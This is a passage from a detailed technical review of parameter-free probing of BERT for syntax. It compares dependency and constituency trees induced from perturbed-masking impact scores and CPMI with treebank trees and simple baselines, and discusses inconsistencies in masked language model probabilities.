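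Such a measure might produce worse trees, though. Wu and colleagues got better trees from Dist than from Prob, possibly because the vector contains grammatical information that hardly affects which word BERT predicts. If so, Dist is useful for finding grammar because it measures more than influence on the prediction.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

CPMI is symmetric when BERT's probabilities all belong to one joint distribution, meaning a single assignment of probabilities to whole sentences. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates what can happen otherwise with a text of two words, each of which can only be *y* or *n*. Suppose that a model makes these estimates:

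$$P(x_2{=}y) = 0.9, \quad P(x_1{=}y \mid x_2{=}y) = 0.9, \quad P(x_1{=}y) = 0.1, \quad P(x_2{=}y \mid x_1{=}y) = 0.1$$

The probability of *yy* is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if we start from the second word, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if we start from the first. The CPMI for predicting the first word is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which suggests that the words attract each other. The CPMI for predicting the second word is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, which suggests that they repel each other. Adding the two directions, as Hoover and colleagues do, gives exactly zero and hides the contradiction.

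*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains how such contradictions can arise. A joint distribution over sentences of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$ has $|V|^L - 1$ free values, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A masked model that predicts each token from all the others has $L(|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$ free values. In the two-word example, the masked model has four, although three are enough to fix the distribution. A model that works from left to right has exactly three, one for the first word and two for the second, so its predictions cannot contradict each other in this way. The extra values make contradictions possible, but the size of those contradictions has to be measured by experiment.

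Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a better-trained model with BERT's architecture, on 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as *brown cats*, *brown dogs*, *white cats* and *white dogs* in the same sentence. To be consistent with each other, the eight probabilities of one word given the other must satisfy an equation, so any seven determine the eighth. The calculated value differed from RoBERTa's own by about 0.8 in natural logarithms on average, so one was typically more than twice the other.

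Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, ran a similar test on BERT itself. They changed two words in a text, $A$ and $B$, to $A'$ and $B'$, once with $A$ first and once with $B$ first. At each step they recorded the logarithm of the ratio between the new word's probability and the old one's. If the probabilities are consistent, these logarithms add up to the same total in both orders. The difference $\delta$ between the totals had an average size of 0.644 for the smaller version of BERT and 0.798 for the larger, over 300 tests each. It was exactly zero for GPT-2, which predicts from left to right and has a joint distribution by construction.

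This test has a direct consequence for CPMI. Let $C(a,b)$ be the CPMI for predicting $a$ minus the CPMI for predicting $b$. If we write out $C$ for the four pairs, the probabilities with both words masked cancel, which leaves

$$\delta = C(A',B) - C(A,B) - C(A',B') + C(A,B')$$

If CPMI were symmetric for all four pairs, $\delta$ would be zero. When $|\delta|$ is 0.644, the two directions must differ by at least 0.16 for at least one pair, and may differ by much more. Sana and colleagues also found larger inconsistencies where the tokens influenced each other more, so the most interesting pairs may be the least consistent.

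A masked model may still have a joint distribution. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) points out that each order of filling in the words can give probabilities that add up to 1, but different orders may disagree. If they do, CPMI is not the mutual information of any single distribution.

In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) used an algorithm from statistics to find joint distributions over pairs of words whose conditional probabilities are as close as possible to BERT's. They compared the result with the simplest alternative, which is to mask both words and multiply BERT's two predictions as if the words were independent. They scored both by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the true words more probability. For adjacent words in one set of English sentences, multiplying gave 74.7 and the fitted distribution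 gave 21.6. The fitted distribution even predicted one word from the other slightly better than BERT did, at 13.3 against 13.8.

Perturbed masking never multiplies the two predictions, so the independence assumption does not affect it. However, a fitted distribution would give a CPMI that is symmetric by definition. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Each pair took more than 28,000 runs of BERT, so a 20-word sentence, which has 190 pairs, would need over five million.

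The asymmetry made little difference to Hoover and colleagues' trees, and Dist and Prob don't have to be symmetric. A CPMI that differs between directions still correctly measures how BERT's probabilities change when a word is masked. But the inconsistencies undermine inferences from those changes about the statistics of English.

### Influence, statistical dependence and grammar

Saying that one word depends on another can mean three things. First, it can mean that one word influences the other inside the model, which is what impact scores measure. Second, it can mean that the words are statistically dependent, so that, given the rest of the sentence, the presence of one makes the other more or less likely. This is a property of the language itself. BERT can only estimate it, and the estimates may be inaccurate and inconsistent. Third, it can mean that the words have a grammatical relation,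 such as the link between a verb and its subject, in an analysis of the sentence's structure.

The statistical association between two words can differ from their grammatical relation. Hoover and colleagues compare "Several ravens flew out of their nests to confront the invading mongoose" with a version in which pigs confront an invading shrubbery. The two sentences have the same dependency tree, but *flew* is much more predictable from *ravens* than from *pigs*. *Ravens* and *nests* are also strongly associated, but the tree does not link them directly, because *nests* attaches to *flew*.

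Still, there is some reason to expect an overlap. Hoover and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, among pairs of words the same distance apart, the part of speech of one word was more informative about the part of speech of the other when the two were grammatically linked. This tendency across many pairs makes it reasonable to look for trees in an impact matrix. But it does not guarantee that the strongest scores in a particular sentence will fall on its grammatical links, even if BERT estimated the statistics perfectly.

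## Agreement with trees drawn by linguists

A high impact score does not necessarily mark a grammatical link, so researchers have compared impact scores with treebanks to see how often they agree. An impact matrix has a number for every ordered pair of words, but a dependency tree for a sentence of $n$ words has only $n-1$ links, so a program has to choose which links to keep. It usually looks for the tree with the highest total score.

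### From a matrix to a tree

The table below shows invented impacts for "She reads books". Each entry is the score for attaching the row's word to the column's word as its head. This convention matches how Wu and colleagues interpreted the column for *different*, which strongly affected the predictions of the words it heads.

| Word to attach | Head *She* | Head *reads* | Head *books* |
|---|---|---|---|
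| *She* | – | 5 | 6 |
| *reads* | 3 | – | 8 |
| *books* | 2 | 7 | – |

Giving each word its highest-scoring head doesn't work here, because *reads* would attach to *books* and *books* to *reads*, which makes a loop instead of a tree. If the program is given *reads* as the root, only three trees are possible.

| Tree | Total score | Crossing links? |
|---|---|---|
| *She* and *books* both attach to *reads* | 5 + 7 = 12 | No |
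| *She* attaches to *books*, *books* to *reads* | 6 + 7 = 13 | Yes |
| *books* attaches to *She*, *She* to *reads* | 2 + 5 = 7 | Yes |

If each link is an arc above the sentence and a vertical line runs down to the root, an arc between *She* and *books* passes over *reads* and crosses that line.

The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm (CLE) allows crossings, so it returns the tree with a score of 13. It first gives every word except the root its best head. If some of these links form a loop, it merges the looped words into one unit, breaks the loop in the way that lowers the score the least, and repeats until no loops remain.

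The Eisner algorithm searches only trees without crossings, which linguists call projective trees. It finds the best trees for short runs of neighbouring words and combines them into trees for longer runs, without listing every possible tree. In the example it returns the tree with a score of 12, which is also the correct one. Crossings are rare in English treebanks, so excluding them adds grammatical information that does not come from BERT.

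The tree also depends on the choice of root. If the program could choose any root in the example, it would choose *books*, because attaching both other words to *books* scores 6 + 8 = 14. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues took the correct root from the treebank. They acknowledged that this may raise the scores slightly, and they also gave every baseline the correct root.

### Dependency trees from Dist and Prob

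Wu and colleagues tested the trees on two sets of English sentences. WSJ10 contains 7,422 sentences of at most about ten words from the Penn Treebank, which they converted to Universal Dependencies. PUD contains the 1,000 longer sentences they used for the heatmaps. The right-chain baseline attaches every word to the next one, and "random BERT" is the same network with random instead of trained parameters. The scores below are UAS, the percentage of words with the correct head.

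| Method | PUD | WSJ10 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisner with Dist | 41.7 | 58.6 |
| Eisner with Prob | 34.1 | 52.7 |
| CLE with Dist | 33.2 | 51.5 |
| Right chain | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| Left chain | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Random BERT | 10.2 | 16.9 |

Random BERT's low scores show that the correct root and the tree algorithm can't produce this agreement by themselves. BERT's training accounts for more than 30 points on PUD. However, the best BERT trees beat the right chain, which needs no model, by only 9.1 points on WSJ10 and 6.7 on PUD. Wu and colleagues concluded that the links BERT had learned were mostly simple and local.

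Even that lead depends on using Dist and Eisner. Replacing Dist with Prob, or Eisner with CLE, puts the PUD score below the chain's. Wu and colleagues compared these options by their treebank scores, so the treebank slightly influenced the best result, although nobody trained anything on it.

UAS also counts a link as wrong when it joins the right two words in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues therefore also reported UUAS, which ignores direction, and neutral edge direction (NED), which is more lenient than UUAS. NED accepts a word's proposed head if the treebank marks it as the word's head, the word's dependent or the head of the word's head.

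Their example, "It closed on Sunday", shows how the three scores differ. The treebank makes *Sunday* the head of *on*, and BERT's tree reverses that link. If *on* then attaches to *closed*, UAS counts only the link from *It* as correct, one of three. UUAS also counts the link between *on* and *Sunday*. NED counts all three, because in the treebank *closed* is the head of *Sunday*, which is the head of *on*.

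| PUD | UAS | UUAS | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisner with Dist | 41.7 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| Right chain | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |

BERT's lead over the chain grows from 6.7 points to 12.2 and then 28.4, so many of its apparent errors on PUD are links between closely related words that point in the opposite direction or skip a level.

### Splitting sentences into phrases

Linguists also draw constituency trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. In "It closed on Sunday", the phrase *on Sunday* lies inside the verb phrase *closed on Sunday*. To find such phrases, Wu and colleagues built MART (matrix-based top-down parser), which cuts a sentence in two and then cuts the parts again until only single words remain. To choose a cut, it uses the averages of the four rectangles described earlier, with $L$ for the left part and $R$ for the right:

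$$\text{score} = \bar{\mathcal{F}}_{LL} + \bar{\mathcal{F}}_{RR} - \bar{\mathcal{F}}_{LR} - \bar{\mathcal{F}}_{RL}$$

The averages leave out the diagonal of the matrix. If we count the average within a single word as zero, the invented matrix given earlier for "It closed on Sunday" gives the following scores for the three possible cuts.

| Cut | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *It* / *closed on Sunday* | 0 + 6.5 − 3.3 − 2.0 | 1.2 |
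| *It closed* / *on Sunday* | 5.0 + 8.5 − 4.3 − 2.8 | 6.5 |
| *It closed on* / *Sunday* | 3.8 + 0 − 6.0 − 4.7 | −6.8 |

The parser would keep *on Sunday* together but separate it from *closed*, so it would find the prepositional phrase and miss the verb phrase.

The baseline is a right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the first word of the remainder, and so on. For this sentence it gives *It* / *closed* / *on Sunday* with the correct nesting. English phrases often have this shape. Wu and colleagues built a preference for it into MART by always separating the first word after a cut from the words that follow. They added this preference because the parsers they compared MART with had the same bias, and they report that removing it lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

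The measure is F1, which combines the share of a parser's phrases that are in the treebank with the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser finds. PTB23 is the standard test portion of the Penn Treebank. ON-LSTM is a recurrent language model whose architecture favours nested structure, and the table gives the score for its best layer. The last five rows show accuracy by phrase type.

| | MART | Right-branching | ON-LSTM |
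|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on WSJ10 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| F1 on PTB23 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Noun phrases | 44.6 | 25.0 | 61.4 |
| Verb phrases | 47.0 | 71.8 | 51.9 |
| Prepositional phrases | 50.6 | 42.4 | 55.4 |
| Clauses (S) | 66.1 | 74.2 | 54.2 |
| Subordinate clauses (SBAR) | 51.9 | 68.8 | 15.4 |

MART is more than three times as accurate as ON-LSTM on subordinate clauses, and Wu and colleagues suggested that BERT learned about clauses from training on long stretches of text. But the right-branching baseline, which uses no model, does better still on these clauses, so MART's advantage over ON-LSTM may come largely from the shape of its trees. Noun phrases, which make up 38.5% of all phrases in the test set, are better evidence of what BERT learned, because MART finds them far more often than the right-branching baseline does.

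Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) re-examined these results in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* and found them inconclusive. When they scored MART's trees against right-branching trees instead of the treebank's trees, F1 rose from 58.0 to 78.6 on the short sentences and from 42.1 to 56.1 on PTB23. MART's trees are therefore more similar to right-branching trees than to the linguists' trees. English grammar alone doesn't explain this, because the treebank's own trees match right-branching trees much less closely, with F1 scores of 56.7 and 39.8.

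Niu and colleagues also replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, and MART still scored 51.6 and 29.7. They took this as a sign that the parsing algorithm itself contains information about what trees look like. Using BERT's vectors raises those scores by 6.4 and 12.4 points.

Niu and colleagues then tested the impacts without building trees, by correlating them with Roark-Hollingshead distance, which measures how high up in the linguists' tree two neighbouring words first belong to the same phrase. In "My dog is cute" it is 1/4 between *My* and *dog*, 3/4 between *dog* and *is*, and 2/4 between *is* and *cute*. If words in the same small phrase affect each other most, high impacts should go with low distances, and the correlation should be strongly negative. They found weak positive correlations instead, averaging between 0.15 and 0.30 per sentence. This is a serious problem for the idea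 behind MART, although the test covers only neighbouring words and MART also uses impacts between distant ones.

Another of their results suggests that MART is a poor tool for recovering trees. They proved that these distances determine the whole tree, at least when every phrase has two parts. Yet when they gave MART the distances in place of BERT's vectors, it scored only 67.0 and 50.1. These figures show that MART can lose much of the structure in its input, though they aren't a strict upper limit for BERT, because the distances are not impact scores.

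A different procedure obtained more from the same size of BERT. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, adapted the tests that linguists use to decide whether a run of words is a phrase. For every run, they

- replaced it with a single [MASK] and measured how much the vectors of the surrounding words changed;
- replaced the text on each side of it with a [MASK] and measured how much its own vectors changed;
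- moved it to the front or the end of the sentence, set off by commas, and measured the changes throughout.

Li and Lu expected real phrases to cause smaller changes than arbitrary runs of words. After adjusting for length, they chose the tree with the lowest total change. Their F1 on PTB23 was 49.0, nearly seven points above MART. Accuracy rose to 65% for noun phrases and 74% for prepositional phrases but fell to 39% for verb phrases, so the improvement did not come from imitating a right-branching tree. They trained no parameters but used treebank sentences to choose which of BERT's layers to read.

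### Trees from CPMI

Hoover and colleagues built trees from CPMI, the logarithmic counterpart of Prob. They used the Eisner algorithm without supplying a root, since UUAS doesn't require one. They tested BERT and several other pretrained models on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT; XLNet, which learned to predict words in many different orders; and BART, which learned to restore damaged text. They used Word2Vec to estimate ordinary PMI.

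The table separates links between neighbouring words from longer ones. Recall is the share of the treebank's links that a method finds, and precision is the share of the method's proposed links that are correct.

| Method | UUAS, all links | Recall, neighbours | Recall, longer links | Precision, longer links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbours | .49 | 1 | 0 | – |
| DistilBERT | .48 | .72 | .24 | .32 |
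| BERT large | .47 | .81 | .13 | .24 |
| BERT base | .46 | .72 | .21 | .27 |
| XLNet base | .45 | .66 | .25 | .29 |
| XLNet large | .41 | .61 | .22 | .23 |
| BART large | .38 | .64 | .13 | .16 |
| Word2Vec | .39 | .59 | .19 | .19 |
| Random trees | .22 | .34 | .10 | .08 |

No model beats the rule that links each word to its neighbour. The larger BERT comes close mainly because it also tends to link neighbours. Its precision and recall for neighbours imply that about 72% of its links join neighbouring words, compared with 49% in the treebank, and it finds longer links hardly more often than random trees do. XLNet finds nearly twice as many of these longer links. Hoover and colleagues suggest that learning to predict words in many orders made XLNet's predictions depend on a wider range of words.

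They also built random trees that had the same mix of link lengths as the correct tree. These scored .37 on the full sentences, so BERT's .46 reflects more than the mix of lengths. But on sentences of up to ten words, the random trees scored .51 and BERT base .52. Agreement on such short sentences is weak evidence of grammar because there are few ways to connect the words.

Perhaps individual words, such as *ravens* and *nests*, carry too much meaning for their statistics to follow grammar. To test this, Hoover and colleagues calculated CPMI for parts of speech, such as noun and adjective, instead of words. They trained a small classifier to predict the part of speech at each position from the model's vectors, and compared its predictions with and without the other word. BERT base had the best UUAS, .48, and the other results ranged from .32 to .45. Even with this training on a treebank,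 the method didn't beat the neighbour rule.

Models designed with grammar in mind did no better either. ON-LSTM scored .44, the same as an ordinary recurrent network, and .45 when its training included reconstructing treebank trees. Hoover and colleagues also followed a BERT model during training. Its predictions kept improving for about a million steps, but its trees were most accurate after 100,000. The trees were no more accurate for sentences that the models predicted well.

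Hoover and colleagues applied a multilingual BERT to the PUD sentences in 20 languages. CPMI beat the neighbour rule in six of them, all Western European, tied with it in Czech and Russian, and did worse in the other twelve.

| Language | CPMI | Linking neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| German | .46 | .42 |
| Spanish | .48 | .45 |
| English | .43 | .42 |
| Russian | .51 | .51 |
| Chinese | .40 | .45 |
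| Turkish | .48 | .55 |
| Arabic | .45 | .58 |
| Japanese | .34 | .48 |

The English score of .43 is well below the .52 that Wu and colleagues obtained with Dist on the same treebank. The difference between the measures probably explains part of the gap, since Prob also did worse than Dist. But Wu and colleagues used an English-only BERT and supplied the correct root, so the gap doesn't show how much better Dist is.

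### Averaging over the words that could appear

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) worked on the same problem at about the same time in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*. To explain why filling in randomly chosen gaps teaches a model anything about grammar, they proposed that the task makes the model learn which words depend on each other directly. They tested this by building trees from those dependencies.

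Their measure is conditional mutual information, which averages CPMI over the words that could fill the two positions:

$$I(x_i; x_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_j, \text{rest})}{p(x_i \mid \text{rest})}\right]$$

Here "rest" is the sentence with both words hidden, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. For "Several ravens flew", CPMI measures how much the word *ravens* helps predict *flew*. Conditional mutual information measures how much the noun helps predict the verb on average, across plausible nouns and verbs. This average is closer to the idea of a grammatical link, since the link between a subject and its verb doesn't depend on which words fill the two positions.

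To find plausible words for a pair of positions, Zhang and Hashimoto masked both, drew a word for one from BERT's predictions, drew a word for the other given the first, and kept alternating for 2,000 steps. Covering every word pair in a 20-word sentence takes at least 380,000 draws. The procedure also assumes that BERT's probabilities come from one joint distribution, which is only approximately true.

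They gave a mathematical reason to prefer this measure to ordinary PMI. Words in a text about birds are associated because of their shared topic, even when no grammatical link joins them. If $Z$ is the topic, also conditioning on $Z$ can lower the conditional mutual information by at most $2H(Z \mid \text{rest})$, where $H(Z \mid \text{rest})$ is the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading the other words. When those words make the topic obvious, the shared topic can add very little to the score.

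The tests covered 389 sentences of up to ten words and 200 sentences that averaged 24 words. The "conditional PMI" in these tests is essentially CPMI without the averaging. The classic parser is a 2004 system by Klein and Manning that learns from parts of speech.

| Method (UUAS) | Short sentences | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | 58.7 | 50.6 |
| Classic unsupervised parser | 55.9 | 48.8 |
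| Linking neighbours | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Conditional PMI | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary PMI | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| Random trees | 28.5 | 9.1 |

The results without averaging agree closely with those of Hoover and colleagues, who got .52 for BERT base and .53 for linking neighbours on the same set of short sentences. Averaging adds about six points in both columns, which puts the scores above the neighbour rule by 4.6 points on short sentences and 2.9 on longer ones. Zhang and Hashimoto concluded that a better measure of statistical dependence corresponds closely to grammar, and that earlier failures with PMI had made statistical dependence and grammar look more different than they are.

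Hoover and colleagues were less optimistic, because all these scores are close to that of the neighbour rule. It is also doubtful that conditional mutual information has overtaken the classic parser. The copy of the parser that Zhang and Hashimoto trained scored 55.9 on the test sentences, but Hoover and colleagues cite an original result of 63.7 on the complete set of short sentences. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different sets of sentences.

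Averaging raised agreement by six points with the same model and sentences, so the gain must come from a better way of measuring dependence. Some errors in CPMI trees therefore reflect the particular words in a sentence rather than a lack of grammatical information in BERT.

### Sentences with disturbed word order

If impact trees depend mainly on which words stand next to each other, changing the word order should affect them. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, tested this in English, Swedish and Russian, with 10,000 pairs of original and disturbed sentences for each language and type of disturbance. They used three types:

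- changing the order within a short phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday";
- moving whole clauses, as in "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her";
- shuffling all the words, as in "Wanted London go she to to".

Taktasheva and colleagues computed Dist matrices with multilingual BERT and multilingual BART's encoder. They extracted trees using CLE and the correct root, then measured how far UUAS fell when word order was disturbed. Changes within phrases and moved clauses had little effect, while full shuffling lowered UUAS more. The drop was generally smaller for multilingual BART than for multilingual BERT, and often close to zero for the two milder disturbances. They attribute this to BART's training, which included restoring shuffled text.

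The trees could be this stable even if the models didn't recover the original grammar. Both mild disturbances leave most words beside their old neighbours, as Taktasheva and colleagues point out for word order within clauses. Trees that mostly link neighbours would therefore change little under either one but break down under full shuffling, which is the pattern Taktasheva and colleagues found. CLE was also the weaker algorithm in Wu and colleagues' English tests, so its trees may have had few correct links to lose.

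Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the vectors that encode each word's position with random numbers or zeros. They measured the distance between the impact matrices of the original and disturbed sentences. For BERT this distance changed noticeably only with zeros, and for BART it hardly changed. They concluded that the models make little use of position when they build syntactic structure. For perturbed masking, however, they reported the distance between matrices, not the accuracy of the resulting trees, so this is only indirect evidence about grammar.

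### What the low scores mean

Reviewers of Wu and colleagues' paper called the results underwhelming because the trees matched linguists' trees barely better than simple baselines did. Wu and colleagues replied that their scores are a lower bound and that a better method might score higher.

Other work supports this reply. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a linear transformation of BERT's vectors so that the squared distance between two words matched their distance in the dependency tree. This worked for BERT and ELMo but not for the baselines. They used a treebank, so the usual doubt about probes applies, although a linear transformation can memorise less than a larger network. That doubt mostly doesn't apply to Li and Lu's seven-point improvement over MART, because they trained nothing. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting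 the Masked Word?* (2023) reports that probes recovered phrase structure even from models trained only on meaningless sentences generated by a grammar, so filling in masked words can teach a network syntax.

However, a chain gets a UAS of 35.0 without learning anything, so a UAS of 41.7 does not mean that BERT has learned at least 41.7% of English dependency structure. The evidence for grammar is the amount by which a method outscores such baselines.

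Wu and colleagues also proposed that BERT has learned its own syntax, which differs from any scheme designed by linguists. The better UUAS and NED scores fit this idea, as does the choice of *on* as the head of *Sunday*, which is also correct under another established annotation scheme. But the same idea could explain any disagreement with a treebank, so it needs independent support, such as evidence that the trees are useful or that similar models produce similar trees.

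Hoover and colleagues compared the CPMI trees from different models by dividing the number of links that two trees share by the number that appear in either. This overlap was .25 to .48 for pairs of models, but .34 to .57 between a model and the neighbour rule. If each model has its own syntax, the models do not agree on it very well, and many of the links they share may be between neighbours.

The CPMI trees from the larger BERT reflect little more than adjacency, but adjacency can't fully explain the Dist trees. Hoover and colleagues report that about 42% of the correct links in the English PUD sentences join neighbouring words. Even if Wu and colleagues' trees included all of those links, about ten percentage points of their 52.1 UUAS would have to come from longer links, and more if the trees missed any links between neighbours. MART's results for noun phrases also exceed what a right-branching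 tree can achieve.

Dist matrices therefore contain some grammatical information beyond word order, but these experiments don't establish how much. They used pretrained models from 2018 to 2020, and Wu and colleagues did not report their dependency scores by link length. A fairer comparison would compute Dist and CPMI with the same model on the same sentences, without supplying the root, and score links between neighbouring words separately from longer ones.

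## Where the induced trees depart from linguists' trees

An attachment score measures how often two trees disagree, but not which words they disagree about. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, sorted the disagreements by grammatical relation. He repeated Wu and colleagues' best setup (BERT, Dist and the Eisner algorithm) on the PUD sentences and reproduced their scores exactly. For the detailed comparison, he dropped seven sentences in which the treebank and the program numbered the words differently, leaving 993 sentences with 21,047 tokens, including punctuation.

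For 58% of the tokens, the head in the induced tree differs from the head in Universal Dependencies (UD), which follows almost directly from the UAS of 41.7. In 35% of these cases, the induced head is the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. Buder-Gröndahl's counts imply that the root has about 8.0 dependents per sentence in the induced trees and 5.4 in UD.

### Words that attach to the root

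The induced tree for "then the commercial ends" attaches the other three words to *ends*. UD also attaches *then* and *commercial* to *ends*, but it attaches *the* to *commercial*. The induced trees also attach adjectives and numerals to verbs instead of the nouns they modify. For example, *new* attaches to *put* in "this will put new limits on", and the number attaches to *involved* in a sentence about 300,000 people who were involved in something.

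The tendency is stronger when one clause contains another. In "projects include extending the district", *district* attaches to *include*, although it is the object of *extending*. In "I don't know why I chose her", *why* attaches to *know* instead of *chose*. The table shows how the subjects of active verbs attach. A complement clause is one like *he left* in "She said he left". The last column is derived from Buder-Gröndahl's counts.

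| The subject's own clause | Head differs from UD | Subject attaches to the root |
|---|---|---|
| Main clause | 24% | 76% |
| Complement clause | 92% | 60% |
| Adverbial clause | 79% | 37% |
| Relative clause | 81% | 30% |

The induced trees correctly attach 76% of main-clause subjects to the root, but they also wrongly attach 60% of complement-clause subjects to it. Much of the apparent success with main-clause subjects may therefore come from a general tendency to attach words to the root. This tendency can't explain all the errors, because most relative-clause subjects have the wrong head and only 30% of them attach to the root.

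Objects follow a similar pattern. Their heads differ from UD in 15% of cases when the correct head is the root, and in 66% to 78% when the object is in an embedded clause, depending on the type of clause. Buder-Gröndahl concluded that the induced trees lack recursion, the nesting of phrases and clauses inside one another.

Across all relations, the induced head differs from UD's for 27% of the tokens whose UD head is the root and for 72% of the others. Much of the agreement, as well as much of the disagreement, thus involves the root. A trivial tree that attached every word to the correct root would match UD for 30% of the tokens, compared with 42% for BERT's trees by the same count. Wu and colleagues compared BERT with chains and with a random network, but not with this tree.

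### Differences that another annotation scheme would excuse

Some disagreements reflect UD's conventions. UD links content words directly and attaches function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries, to them. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a more prominent place. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the two schemes differ as follows:

| | UD | SUD |
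|---|---|---|
| Root | *chased* | *has* |
| Head of *from* | *room* | *chased* |
| Head of *room* | *chased* | *from* |

UD links the verb directly to the noun, which makes trees more similar across languages. Finnish expresses *from the room* with a single word, *huoneesta*, whose ending replaces the preposition, so the same link can be used in English and Finnish.

The induced trees often treat prepositions as SUD does. In "plenty of other military hardware", *of* attaches to *plenty*, while UD attaches it to *hardware*. In "browse at the morning market", *market* attaches to *at*, while UD attaches it to *browse*. Similarly, in "Clinton's large bank account", *Clinton* attaches to *'s* instead of *account*. Prepositions and the possessive *'s* are the largest group of words with a different head, making up about 15% of all differences.

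Buder-Gröndahl described links in prepositional phrases as systematically reversed, but his counts support only half of this. UD attaches about 600 nouns like *market* directly to the root, and only 97 of them attach to their preposition in the induced trees. Prepositions attach to a word outside their phrase more often, but it isn't always the right word. In phrases that modify a noun, 231 prepositions attach to the root. The modified noun is the root in only about 50 such phrases, so most of these links are wrong under SUD too. He also noted that the reversal becomes unreliable when the phrase modifies a word other than the root.

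SUD might also account for some differences that he did not discuss. It places subordinating conjunctions and the *to* of infinitives higher in the tree, and these words have a different head in 80% of cases. Auxiliaries are harder to judge because the program receives UD's root. With *chased* fixed as the root, *has* can't be the root, whatever BERT has learned. A fair comparison with SUD would have to give the program SUD's root.

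Trained probes give no evidence that BERT generally favours SUD. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on treebanks in both schemes for 13 languages. With multilingual BERT, the probe's UAS was up to 3 points higher for UD in a single layer and 4 points higher when it combined the layers. The exceptions were Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Ordinary supervised parsers scored about the same on both schemes, 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn. Prepositions could still have a strong impact on nouns, because a probe trained on a treebank finds whatever information helps it reproduce the trees, which may differ from the information that most affects BERT's predictions.

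Switching annotation schemes would not make it correct to attach subjects, objects and adjectives to a distant main verb. UD and SUD agree on most of these relations, and Buder-Gröndahl points out that all mainstream theories separate the arguments of a main clause from those of an embedded one. The induced tree for "there was a time" also fails to match either of two standard analyses of determiners. It attaches both *a* and *time* to *was*, whereas UD attaches *a* to *time*, and the many linguists who treat *a* as the head of *a time* would attach *a* to *was* and *time* to *a*.

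Buder-Gröndahl took these results as a reason to doubt that human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. He acknowledged that he had studied one model, one method and one set of English sentences. The differences between the induced trees and linguists' trees count against grammar in BERT only if they don't come from the way the program turns impacts into trees.

### Whether the induced links are local

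Buder-Gröndahl found that a word is on average 3.66 positions from its head in the induced trees and 3.52 in UD. He concluded that a preference for nearby words does not explain the differences between the two. Wu and colleagues had concluded that BERT's links were mostly local, but they did not measure distances. The induced trees also do not simply imitate the right chain, since the induced head is to the left of the word in most of Buder-Gröndahl's examples.

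These distances also suggest that the trees don't follow SUD throughout. Kulmizev and colleagues report that links in an English treebank average 3.13 positions in UD and 2.94 in SUD, so trees that followed SUD should have shorter links than UD trees, not longer ones.

Hoover and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with CPMI. They report that 72% of the links in the smaller BERT's trees join neighbouring words. But their precision and recall imply 72% for the larger BERT and about 62% for the smaller one, so they may have attributed the 72% to the wrong model. Either figure is well above the treebank's 49%.

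An induced tree can have more links between neighbouring words than the treebank tree and still have a longer average link. Suppose the treebank tree has ten links, five between neighbours and five that span six positions, for an average of 3.5. An induced tree with seven links between neighbours and three that span ten positions has an average of 3.7.

The two studies also built different trees. Hoover and colleagues used newspaper sentences and supplied no root. Buder-Gröndahl used PUD, where a smaller share of the correct links join neighbouring words, and supplied the root. Each word that attaches to the root from a distant clause adds a long link and raises the average link length.

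His trees also contain many very short errors. About 200 determiners attach to a preposition, usually the word next to them, as if *the* in *from the room* depended on *from*. The Dist trees could therefore resemble the invented example, with extra links between neighbours and extra links from distant words to the root. Buder-Gröndahl reported only the averages, so whether they do remains an open question.

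The average of 3.66 also includes wrong links, whereas Wu and colleagues were describing the relations that BERT had learned. The correct links could still be mostly short, but checking this would require scores broken down by link length.

### Why the root attracts so many words

Supplying the correct root could cause some of the attraction to it, a possibility that Buder-Gröndahl does not discuss. The Eisner algorithm can't draw a link over a fixed root, so words on one side can never attach to words on the other, and some will attach to the root instead. This is why *She* attached to *reads* in "She reads books", although *books* had the greater impact.

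This can't explain an error like the one in "then the commercial ends". Attaching *the* to *commercial* instead of *ends*, with every other link unchanged, would also have given a valid tree with the same root and no crossing links. Since the algorithm picks the tree with the highest total score, *ends* must have had at least as much impact on *the* as *commercial* did, assuming the program doesn't change the scores of links to the root when it fixes the root.

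The network with random parameters also received the correct root, but its UAS on PUD was only 10.2. If supplying the root were enough to make most words attach to it, the score would have been close to 30%, which is what a tree scores when every word attaches to the root. BERT's learned parameters must therefore contribute to the tendency of words to attach to the root.

In 36 of the 993 sentences, the root has a different head in the induced tree. This shouldn't happen if the program always starts from UD's root, and it remains unexplained. These cases are too few to affect the overall pattern.

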